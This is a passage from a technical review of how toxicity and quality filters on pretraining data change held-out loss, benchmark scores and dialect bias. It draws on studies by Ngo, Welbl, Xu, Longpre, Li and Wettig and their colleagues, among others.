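| The Pile | Document with a word in the lexicon | 7.67% | Elazar and colleagues |
| Common Crawl | Page with at least one hate term | 17.78% | Luccioni and Viviano |
| Common Crawl | Page with at least ten hate terms | 1.16% | Luccioni and Viviano |

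A listed word is weak evidence of harm. Ngo and colleagues print 24 example sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, with listed words such as "abortion", "welfare", "suicide" and "terrorist". About a quarter of the sentences attack someone in the writer's own voice. Others are harmless, such as a headline about nude dancing clubs in Iowa or the remark that a good Christian can live in a country where abortion is legal. The 24 are illustrations, so that proportion may not hold for the full 2.3 percent, but the share of hateful sentences must be lower than 2.3 percent unless the list missed a great many.

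Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for terms in a toxicity lexicon. peS2o, a collection of research papers, had the highest share of documents containing a listed term, at 17 percent. OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data collected from links on Reddit, had 13.8 percent. Papers are long, which gives them more chances to match, and they discuss offensive subjects without being offensive.

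Word lists also miss harmful text. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, so the lexicon caught almost nothing, but the classifier still flagged 5.75 percent of documents. Some of these are false alarms, but Dodge and colleagues note that innuendo and veiled insults need not contain a listed word. Luccioni and Viviano compared a word list with two hate-speech classifiers, which flagged 4.0 and 5.2 percent of pages. Each method found clear hate speech. The totals were close, but the methods often flagged different pages, so similar totals don't prove that any method has found all the abuse.

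Log loss averages over tokens, so these shares don't measure how much weight abusive language has in it. If each flagged sentence in the One Billion Word Benchmark has 25 words and one of them is on the list, listed words make up about 0.1 percent of the text. Removing the flagged examples from the test did not help the filtered model, as the next section discusses.

### Paloma

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma (2023) to score models on each kind of text separately. They split its 16 sources into 546 domains using existing labels, such as the name of a subreddit (a forum on Reddit) or the subject of a paper.

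| Purpose | Sources | Domains | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard corpora | C4, WikiText-103, the Penn Treebank and four other collections | 18 | 11% |
| Fine divisions of common text | Academic papers, Wikipedia, websites, subreddits, program code | 515 | 83% |
| Comparison of dialects | Tweets in African-American and White-aligned English | 2 | 1% |
| Fringe forums | 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere" | 11 | 5% |

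A random sample of a whole corpus contains hardly any text from its smaller domains, so the researchers set an equal target for each domain in a source. The targets were usually 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source. They chose these sizes by scoring a model on repeated samples of C4 and measuring how much the perplexity varied between samples. A weakness is that they sampled whole documents until they reached the target, so the sample for a domain made up of books may contain only a few dozen books.

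Magnusson and colleagues deliberately included three fringe sources in Paloma to measure how well models fit the settings in which toxic language arises, without implying that a good fit is desirable. The sources are the Politically Incorrect board of 4chan, where users post anonymously; Gab, a lightly moderated alternative to Twitter popular with the far right; and nine online communities of the manosphere, a loose movement that shares a masculinist ideology and, in the posts collected, a great deal of hatred of women. Earlier studies had found more hate speech in all three than on mainstream sites. Magnusson and colleagues exclude these sources from Paloma's headline perplexity, along with program code, which they could not check for overlap with the training data.

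The forum scores are a poor measure of toxicity. Gab posts are short and get high perplexities, while Magnusson and colleagues joined 4chan and manosphere posts into long threads, which get lower perplexities because they give a model more context. They conclude that differences between these sources probably reflect length more than abuse. Comparing models on the same forum avoids that problem, but here it added little information. The researchers trained six models on different corpora and compared their rankings on each source with their rankings on eight benchmarks. The correlations for 4chan and the manosphere are identical to those for Dolma, an ordinary mix of web pages, books, papers, code and Reddit posts, so all three sources almost certainly ranked the six models in the same order.

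The larger differences came from filtering, including filtering of material other than abuse. The C4-trained model reached a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of arXiv papers, and two other models trained only on web crawls also had very high perplexities on some texts. One of them, trained on Falcon RefinedWeb, reached 21,652 on files in a programming language for music. More training even raised the loss on 65 domains for the model trained on C4 and on 43 for the model trained on its successor, mC4. In one of these cases, the researchers suspect that mC4's content filter had blocked words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. If so, the filter had a side effect that worsened during training, and an average over all domains would hide it.

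An average over tokens similarly hides differences between words, because the most common 5 percent of the vocabulary dominate it. Magnusson and colleagues compared two Pythia models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. The larger model had a lower perplexity on every domain, but the smaller one predicted some vocabulary entries better. These made up 8.5 percent of entries on a collection of popular websites and 32 percent on the tweets, where they were somewhat more common in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

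A low perplexity on one corpus also does not predict success at a given task. Across the six models, those with lower perplexity on C4 tended to score higher on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark (a correlation of −0.77), while those with lower perplexity on WikiText-103 tended to score lower (+0.83). Six models are too few to trust the exact values, and the researchers warn that the benchmark rankings shifted a good deal during training.

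### Test sets in 2025 and 2026

Some of the older corpora are still in use. Kishino and colleagues took their passages from the Pile in 2025, and *Damage Predicts Recovery* used Wikipedia text in 2026. But availability is a growing problem. Magnusson and colleagues had to drop the Pile from Paloma because access restrictions prevented them from redistributing it. They dropped the International Corpus of English, which linguists designed to represent English around the world, for the same reason.

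Developers also hold out parts of their own data, with recent examples including the validation set of OLMo 3 and the texts that Yandex chose for its scaling laws. Their published descriptions list the kinds of source, such as web pages, code or Reddit. These lists are some help, but they don't show how much of the text is abusive, sexual or in a minority dialect, and those proportions determine how well an aligned model scores.

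The best substitute is an audit of the training corpus, because a test set drawn from it at random has about the same composition. Deas and colleagues audited 12 training corpora, several of them recent. Their classifier labeled 0.18 percent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 as African-American English, compared with 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Most of the 16 automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African-American English. In the main training mix of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, the dialect made up 0.02 percent of documents. At that rate, about four of the 18,523 documents in OLMo 3's validation set would be in African-American English.

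## Why models trained on filtered data score worse

Only 0.6 percent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, and only 2.3 percent of the sentences in the One Billion Word test set contain a blocklisted word. Text this rare can explain why filtered models get worse scores only if the models do extremely badly on it. Two studies from 2021 published enough figures to check this. Their results are early, and their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

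### The cost of two filters

Ngo and colleagues at Cohere started with 366 gigabytes of web text from C4 and the company's own scrapes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all of it to serve as the likelihood filter described earlier. They appended short statements of the racist, nationalist and hateful rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American," to the start of each document. If the model gave any of these statements a log-likelihood above −4, they removed the document. They always applied a word blocklist before this filter, and the two steps together removed 3.7 percent of the data.

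Eleven people at the company labeled samples of the text. They judged 9.4 percent of the documents the filter marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of those it marked for keeping. But 83 percent of the documents marked for removal were harmless, and another 6 percent discussed or opposed harmful views. The published examples of removed pages include a newspaper's request that readers keep their comments civil and an article about Donald Trump's complaints about German cars.

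The researchers then trained models with 355 million parameters and tested them on LAMBADA and the One Billion Word Benchmark. They also had each model continue 5,000 prompts and scored the generated text with the Perspective API.

| Training text | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
| Blocklist only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
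| Blocklist, then likelihood filter | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |
| Blocklist only, plus further training on likelihood-filtered text | 61.89% | 47.65 | 0.80 |

The blocklist raised the log loss on One Billion Word by 0.123 nats, and the two filters together raised it by 0.053. To find out why, Ngo and colleagues searched the test set for blocklisted words and found the hate speech described earlier. They offered it as a partial explanation for the worse scores and based their warning about benchmarks on it.

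The results in the table do not fit this explanation well. The least toxic model beat the blocklist-only model on both tests, although it was trained on a subset of the same text. If the tests mainly rewarded abuse, it should have done worse. Ngo and colleagues take its scores as a sign that the likelihood filter produces a better corpus, but removing at most 3.7 percent more text is a small change for a five-point gain on LAMBADA. Differences between training runs may have contributed. They also trained four models, each on text filtered using a single statement. These models' LAMBADA accuracies ranged from 67.1 to 69.1 percent, and three of them matched or beat the unfiltered model.

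### Removing the flagged examples from the tests

As a direct check, Ngo and colleagues also trained two models with 128 million parameters, one on unfiltered text and one on blocklist-filtered text, and tested each model with and without the examples that contained blocklisted words.

| Training text | Test examples | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | 48.97% | 73.12 |
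| Blocklist-filtered | All | 46.15% | 80.44 |
| Unfiltered | Without blocklisted words | 48.89% | 85.69 |
| Blocklist-filtered | Without blocklisted words | 46.17% | 94.31 |

Removing blocklisted examples from the tests barely changed the filtered model's deficit, which suggests that those examples didn't cause it. The filtered model's perplexity was 10 percent higher on both the full test and the cleaned one, and the gap in log loss was 0.095 nats before the removal and 0.096 after. On LAMBADA, the deficit fell from 2.82 points to 2.72.

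Both models' perplexities rose sharply on the cleaned One Billion Word test, but removing only 2.3 percent of the examples shouldn't have had such a large effect. The unfiltered model's loss rose by 0.159 nats per token. If the removed sentences held 2.3 percent of the tokens, their average loss would have to be −2.45 nats per token to account for this rise, and log loss cannot be negative. The two versions of the test must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the researchers prepared the text. The models can still be compared because both were scored on the same cleaned test, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it would be without this unexplained difference.

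The original test supports the same conclusion on its own. The flagged sentences could account for the whole 0.095-nat gap only if the filtered model had an extra loss of about 4.1 nats on every token in them, including words like "the" and "of". If the extra loss fell only on the blocklisted words, which make up roughly one word in a thousand, it would have to be about 100 nats per word. Even on pages of typesetting code in Paloma, the C4-trained model had a gap of only about 10 nats per token.

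More probably, the blocklist removed harmless text that would have helped, which would make this a collateral penalty. Removing every page with words such as "terrorist" or "welfare" also removes a lot of ordinary news of the kind in this benchmark. The check covers only the blocklist, so the cause of the likelihood filter's smaller penalty is still unknown.

### Loss at different levels of toxicity

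Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind measured the loss on toxic and civil text separately. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for moderating comments. They also trained a smaller model on unfiltered data for comparison.

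| Model | C4 documents kept | Loss, toxicity below 0.1 | Loss, toxicity 0.5 or more | Loss, WikiText-103 | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4 billion parameters | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

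Under the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.90 nats on the most toxic documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic. The filter clearly made the model worse at predicting abuse, as intended. But the most toxic documents are only 0.6 percent of C4, so their contribution to the average is

$$0.006 \times 0.90 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

That is about 3 percent of the 0.17-nat rise on the least toxic documents. Welbl and colleagues report that the strictly filtered model's loss on C4 roughly matches the 417-million-parameter model's loss of 2.62, while the large unfiltered model's loss is 2.37. The overall penalty is therefore about 0.25 nats, and the most toxic documents account for about 2 percent of it.

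The 0.6 percent is a share of documents, but log loss averages over tokens, so the estimate is too low if toxic documents are longer than others, as they usually are. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that highly toxic documents in a version of C4 were about 2.5 times the usual length. Correcting for this raises the toxic documents' contribution to about 0.013 nats, or 5 percent of the overall penalty. They would have to be about 27 times as long as the others to account for half of the penalty.

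Most of the penalty comes from documents that are neither very civil nor very toxic. This is clearest at the 0.1 threshold, where filtering raised the loss on documents scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 from 2.43 to 2.59. If the test documents have the same mix of scores as the training documents, the contributions are as follows.

| Toxicity score | Share of documents | Rise in loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
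| Below 0.1 | 57% | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 42% | 0.16 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.6% | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.083 |

The measured rise was 0.11 nats, somewhat more than this total, probably because the shares again count documents instead of tokens. The middle group accounts for about four fifths of the estimated total. A moderator using the recommended thresholds would not remove any of these documents. The model predicts them worse mainly because the filter removed so many documents like them.

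Results on other tests also suggest that toxic text in the test sets does not explain the worse scores. On WikiText-103, which probably contains little abuse, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.27 nats, slightly more than on C4. On LAMBADA, it lowered accuracy from 50.1 to 34.9 percent, while the smaller model, which had about the same loss on C4 as the filtered one, scored 41.9 percent. This may be because LAMBADA consists of fiction. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most profane, sexual and toxic part of the Pile, even though a quality classifier rated them highly. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 probably removes a lot of stories and dialogue, which are the most useful training text for LAMBADA.

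The mildest filter offered a much better tradeoff between toxicity and performance. It raised the loss on the most toxic documents by 0.54 nats and on the least toxic by only 0.03, and it lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points. When Welbl and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44 percent of the prompts. The mildest filter cut this to 28 percent and the strictest to 17 percent, so the mildest achieved more than half of the strictest filter's reduction.

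The study lacks a control model trained on a random 22 percent of C4, so part of the higher loss may come from having less text. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets. Human raters found the filtered models' writing about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's, so the large rise in loss did not make the text noticeably worse to read.

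### Dialects and minority identities

Toxicity filters remove some harmless text because their classifiers make systematic mistakes. Welbl and colleagues scored tweets with the Perspective API and found that 27.9 percent of those in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in White-Aligned English. The average scores were 0.36 and 0.26 respectively. Both are above even the mildest threshold used to filter training data, so these filters probably remove a lot of informal writing in any dialect, and more in African-American English.

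The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African-American English worse than tweets in White-Aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 nats. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the one for African-American English more. The unfiltered model did equally well on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.41 nats each), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among sentences about people from four ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on those about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised that loss the most.

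A word blocklist can also change the relative frequency of a dialect's features in the training text. Deas and colleagues counted grammatical features of African-American English in C4 with and without its blocklist. The blocklist made every feature rarer, but some more than others. The feature they detected most often before filtering was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", and it was far less prominent afterwards.

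In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on a version of GPT-2, all of which work on an existing model instead of its original training data. The first was further training on civil comments. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. The third, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on civil text. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. This last method doesn't change GPT-2's perplexity, so the researchers reported perplexity only for the other three, on four sets of tweets. Two of the sets contained matched versions of the same messages in different dialects. The table gives the perplexities as rises in log loss, so that sets with different starting points can be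 compared.

| Tweets | GPT-2's perplexity | Rise after further training | Rise with PPLM | Rise with GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-Aligned English, toxic | 70 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| White-Aligned English, non-toxic | 62 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| African-American English, non-toxic | 193 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority identity | 129 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.09 |

All three methods in the table were meant to worsen the prediction of toxic tweets. Per token, they worsened the prediction of harmless tweets that mention a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", even more.

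The result for dialect is weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. They describe the increase in perplexity on African-American English as disproportionately large, and after further training it did rise by 347, compared with 94 for White-Aligned English. But GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was already 3.1 times as high before that training, and in log loss the increases for the two dialects differ by only 0.03 to 0.11 nats. The gap becomes very large when the methods are applied more strongly. At the strongest GeDi setting in the comparison, perplexity on African-American English was 384.5 times that on White-Aligned English.

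Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare GPT-2's own continuations with those produced using each of the four methods. The crowdworkers found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but that continuations of African-American English prompts were less fluent and more likely to change the subject than continuations of White-Aligned English prompts.

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the labeled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words for minorities appear unusually often among the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Any filter that relies on such a classifier makes the same errors.

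The same errors distort the grading of filtered models. Welbl and colleagues found that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's high-scoring samples, compared with 30.2 percent of the most strictly filtered model's. As real abuse becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags. When the researchers also screened the output with a second classifier, the remaining high-scoring samples included a description of Belgian-style beer and an advertisement for double-bass lessons.

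Filtering can also make a model worse at recognizing abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations of text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one. A developer might want a model that recognizes insults but does not write them, and held-out loss does not measure the two abilities separately.

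### Why a small gap does not prove low bias

A large gap in loss between two groups is evidence of bias, but the reverse does not hold. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that screens a model's output. The program draws a whole text *x* from the model and accepts it with probability *c*(*x*); otherwise it draws again. Suppose that *c*(*x*) is 1 for text the classifier approves and a tiny number ε for text it rejects. The probability of ending up with the text *x* is then

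$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

Z is the overall chance of accepting a draw, so it cannot exceed 1, and *c*(*x*) is never less than ε. It follows that the new probability is at least ε times the old one. For a text of *n* tokens, taking logarithms and dividing by *n* gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_c(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

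Suppose the classifier rejects every text that mentions a female actor and ε is one in 100 million. The filtered system would almost never write about female actors. Yet ln(1/ε) is only 18.4, so the loss on a 1,000-token article about one of them could rise by at most about 0.018 nats per token. The rejection adds to the loss only once per document, so the increase per token is small when the document is long. A mostly terrible mixture of models can get a good score for the same reason.

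The bound is much looser for short texts (0.92 nats per token for a 20-token tweet), so a test made of short texts is more likely to expose this kind of bias.

The proof covers only filters on output, but Welbl and colleagues explain why filtered training data raises the same concern. If a model matched the distribution of its training text exactly, filtering its output and training a new model on what is left would be equivalent to filtering the original training text. If the new model learned perfectly, it would have the same small gaps in loss and the same bias. Real training is imperfect and can make a bias larger or smaller, so the gaps observed in practice don't follow the bound exactly. Testers still have to read a model's output to find out whether it avoids a subject.

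### Larger comparisons of filtered data

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters on a wider range of tasks. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile, then fine-tuned each one on the tasks before testing it. The scores below are averages over many question-answering datasets, on subjects from biomedicine to common sense, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

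| Text removed from C4 | Data left | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

These questions have nothing to do with toxicity, so the drops in score are collateral or general penalties. The drops confirm the direction of the earlier results but are modest. Removing the most extreme 2 percent of the data did not lower the average score.

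Longpre and colleagues' thresholds are not comparable with those of Welbl and colleagues. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the data in the Longpre study, while only 0.6 percent of documents in the Welbl study scored that high. One reason is that Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist had removed 21 percent of the tokens. A test set drawn from the version without it would contain much more toxic text, so the intended penalty on that test set would be correspondingly larger.

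Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that scores may have fallen because the models had less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8 percent of the data raised the average score. Filtering for text quality also raised it, even when the filter removed more than half of the data. The kind of text removed evidently matters too. Toxic text tends to come from the same places as useful text, especially books and varied web pages. When the researchers left books out of the Pile, the models wrote less toxic text but became worse at answering questions and recognizing toxicity.

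The models trained on data filtered most strictly for toxicity were the worst at recognizing it. The model trained on data with the least toxic text removed did best on every dataset. These results confirm the small fall in detection that Welbl and colleagues found.

### Toxic data as preparation for alignment

More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic training data can make the finished model better behaved. They started from the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, rare patterns overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare patterns. If toxicity is a rare and badly separated concept in a model trained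 on clean text, suppressing it will also disturb other concepts.

They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, from 0 to 25 percent of the total. Before detoxification, models trained on more 4chan were more toxic but also better at recognizing toxicity. To detoxify a model, they found the internal directions that best separated toxic from civil text and shifted the model's activity along them as it generated text, a method called steering. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, and measured log loss on a sample of OpenWebText.

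| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
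| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data has a large advantage on the ToxiGen prompts. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its loss increased much less. Its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts is slight. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, its toxicity score is 13.3, compared with 14.3 for the clean model. The benefit peaked when around 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan and declined at higher proportions.

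Li and colleagues found a similar result when they moved from steering to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the clean model had a toxicity of 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the model with 10 percent 4chan data had 13.0. The toxic data helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, where the scores were 28.0 and 25.8.

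In the models that had not been detoxified, adding 4chan to the training data raised held-out loss on OpenWebText from 2.60 to 2.62, even though the total amount of training text had grown. More abuse in the training data therefore does not always improve a model's score on ordinary web text. The change was also so small that a developer relying on this test would have had almost no warning that the two models respond very differently to detoxification.

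The toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, which has known errors. The models trained with 4chan data also saw more text in total, and much of the extra text was conversation, which is less common in C4. So the comparison does not show whether the same amount of civil forum discussion would have brought some of the same benefit.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in filtering alone. The researchers scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and trained it further on school mathematics, which tends to erode refusals. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

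| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

A language model rewrote unsafe pages as explanations that keep the facts and add context. In one example, a page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest text did worse because it had never learned what unsafe text looks like. They warn that keeping only safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. With rewriting and the other additions, their models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on raw web text, so rewriting seems to avoid much of the collateral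 penalty of filtering. A model trained this way would presumably still have a higher loss on the original abusive pages, because it learned the facts in different words.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's alignment more than only filtering out discussions of misbehaving ones. According to the paper, filtering still has a role in removing especially harmful examples and keeping models ignorant of selected technical subjects.

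The argument for keeping toxic data does not directly apply to dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained to refuse questions about a removed subject only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. Recognizing toxicity is harder, because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of words the model has often seen in harmless contexts. In their experiments, filtering individual tokens made it easier to train refusals on the removed subject, while removing whole documents made models harder to control.

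Targeting individual tokens could also reduce the unintended harm from toxicity filters, because the harmless parts of a flagged document stay in the training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity and suppresses the influence of the worst ones during training. The method cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an uncensored model. A proxy model with 7.5 times fewer parameters was enough to find the harmful tokens, which reduces the computation needed.

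Developers still remove some text from pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content. The developers then trained one copy of the model for general capabilities and another for safety, and combined what the two had learned in the final model.

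## What benchmark questions reward, and how that shapes training data

Developers remove some text from training data for safety, among other reasons, but much filtering is meant to raise benchmark scores. Developers keep the version of the data whose model scores highest. Benchmark questions have their own subjects and styles, so they favor some training text over other text, much as a held-out corpus does.

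MMLU and HellaSwag come up often in this work. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as anatomy and US politics. In HellaSwag, the model reads a short passage, usually about an everyday activity, and has to pick the most sensible ending.

### The best training mix for each benchmark

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, worked out which web pages each of these two benchmarks favors. They started with 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after removing junk and duplicates, and defined 24 topics (such as health or sports) and 24 formats (such as tutorial or comment section). They had a very large language model assign one topic and one format to each of about 80,000 pages, then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it about 93 percent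 of the time.

They then searched for the best proportions, separately for topics and for formats:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 categories.
2. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture.
3. They measured each model's loss on the right answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte.
4. They fitted a regression, made up of many decision trees, that predicts this loss from the proportions of the mixture.
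5. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, without letting any category exceed 6.5 times its share of the corpus.

To check the regression, the researchers set aside 50 mixtures and predicted their ranking. The rank correlation with the measured losses was between 0.86 and 0.94.

The table shows the factor by which the best mix for each benchmark multiplies a category's share of the corpus. A value of 1 means no change. The last two columns give the same figures for two widely used quality filters, which keep the web pages that a classifier rates highest.

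| Kind of page | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 6.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| History | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Health | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Home and hobbies | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Adult | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Academic writing | 6.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
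| Tutorials | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Comment sections | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Creative writing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The two benchmarks favor very different text. HellaSwag favors tutorials, which is unsurprising because many of its passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles.

To test the predictions, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens of each mix, combining the best topics with the best formats, and evaluated them on nine benchmarks.

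| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus in its original proportions | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Best mix for MMLU | 33.2 | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| Best mix for HellaSwag | 30.2 | 61.4 | 53.9 |
| Best mix for both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

Each mix improved the score on its own benchmark. The MMLU mix lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.4 points, and the HellaSwag mix did not improve the MMLU score. Wettig and colleagues conclude that what people call data quality depends on the task. They warn that the predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

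### Opposite verdicts on the same filter

The same researchers also trained models on text chosen by the two quality filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier considers educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages whose words and word pairs resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. They also made an imitation of each filter that matched its proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out text from the original corpus.

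| Training text | Held-out perplexity | Benchmark average | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 12.1 | 51.6 | |
| FineWeb-Edu | 14.7 | 54.2 | 100% |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 12.9 | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 14.0 | 55.1 | 100% |
| Random pages in DCLM-fasttext's proportions | 12.5 | 52.8 | 35% |

Both filters improve benchmark scores but worsen perplexity, so a developer's decision to adopt them would depend on which measure they used. FineWeb-Edu raised the log loss by 0.19 nats and DCLM-fasttext by 0.15. Developers adopt such filters as improvements, yet these increases are in the same range as those from the blocklist of Ngo and colleagues (0.12 nats) and the strictest toxicity filter of Welbl and colleagues (about 0.25 nats), although the models and test texts differ.

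Each test favors certain training data. The held-out text has the same proportions as the unfiltered web, including its product pages and advertisements, so it favors a model trained on those proportions. The benchmark average favors FineWeb-Edu because that dataset's developers had tuned it on the same benchmarks, except that Wettig and colleagues count the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science exam questions, separately.

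Imitating only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of subjects and formats brought 84 percent of its average gain (73 percent of its gain on MMLU) and about a third of its increase in log loss. Its choice of pages within each category accounted for the rest of both. FineWeb-Edu's measure of quality is therefore mostly a preference for certain subjects and formats. Most of DCLM-fasttext's gain, by contrast, depends on which pages it picks within a category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that it may respond to things their labels miss, such as misspellings or factual errors. All these percentages are approximate because they rest on differences of a few points between models.

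When the researchers applied the FineWeb-Edu filter within each category but took the category proportions from the best mix for both benchmarks, the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5, the average rose to 56.2 and perplexity fell from 14.7 to 13.8. Much of the filter's weakness on HellaSwag evidently came from the shortage of tutorials and everyday subjects in the data it selected.

### Perplexity as a test of data pruning

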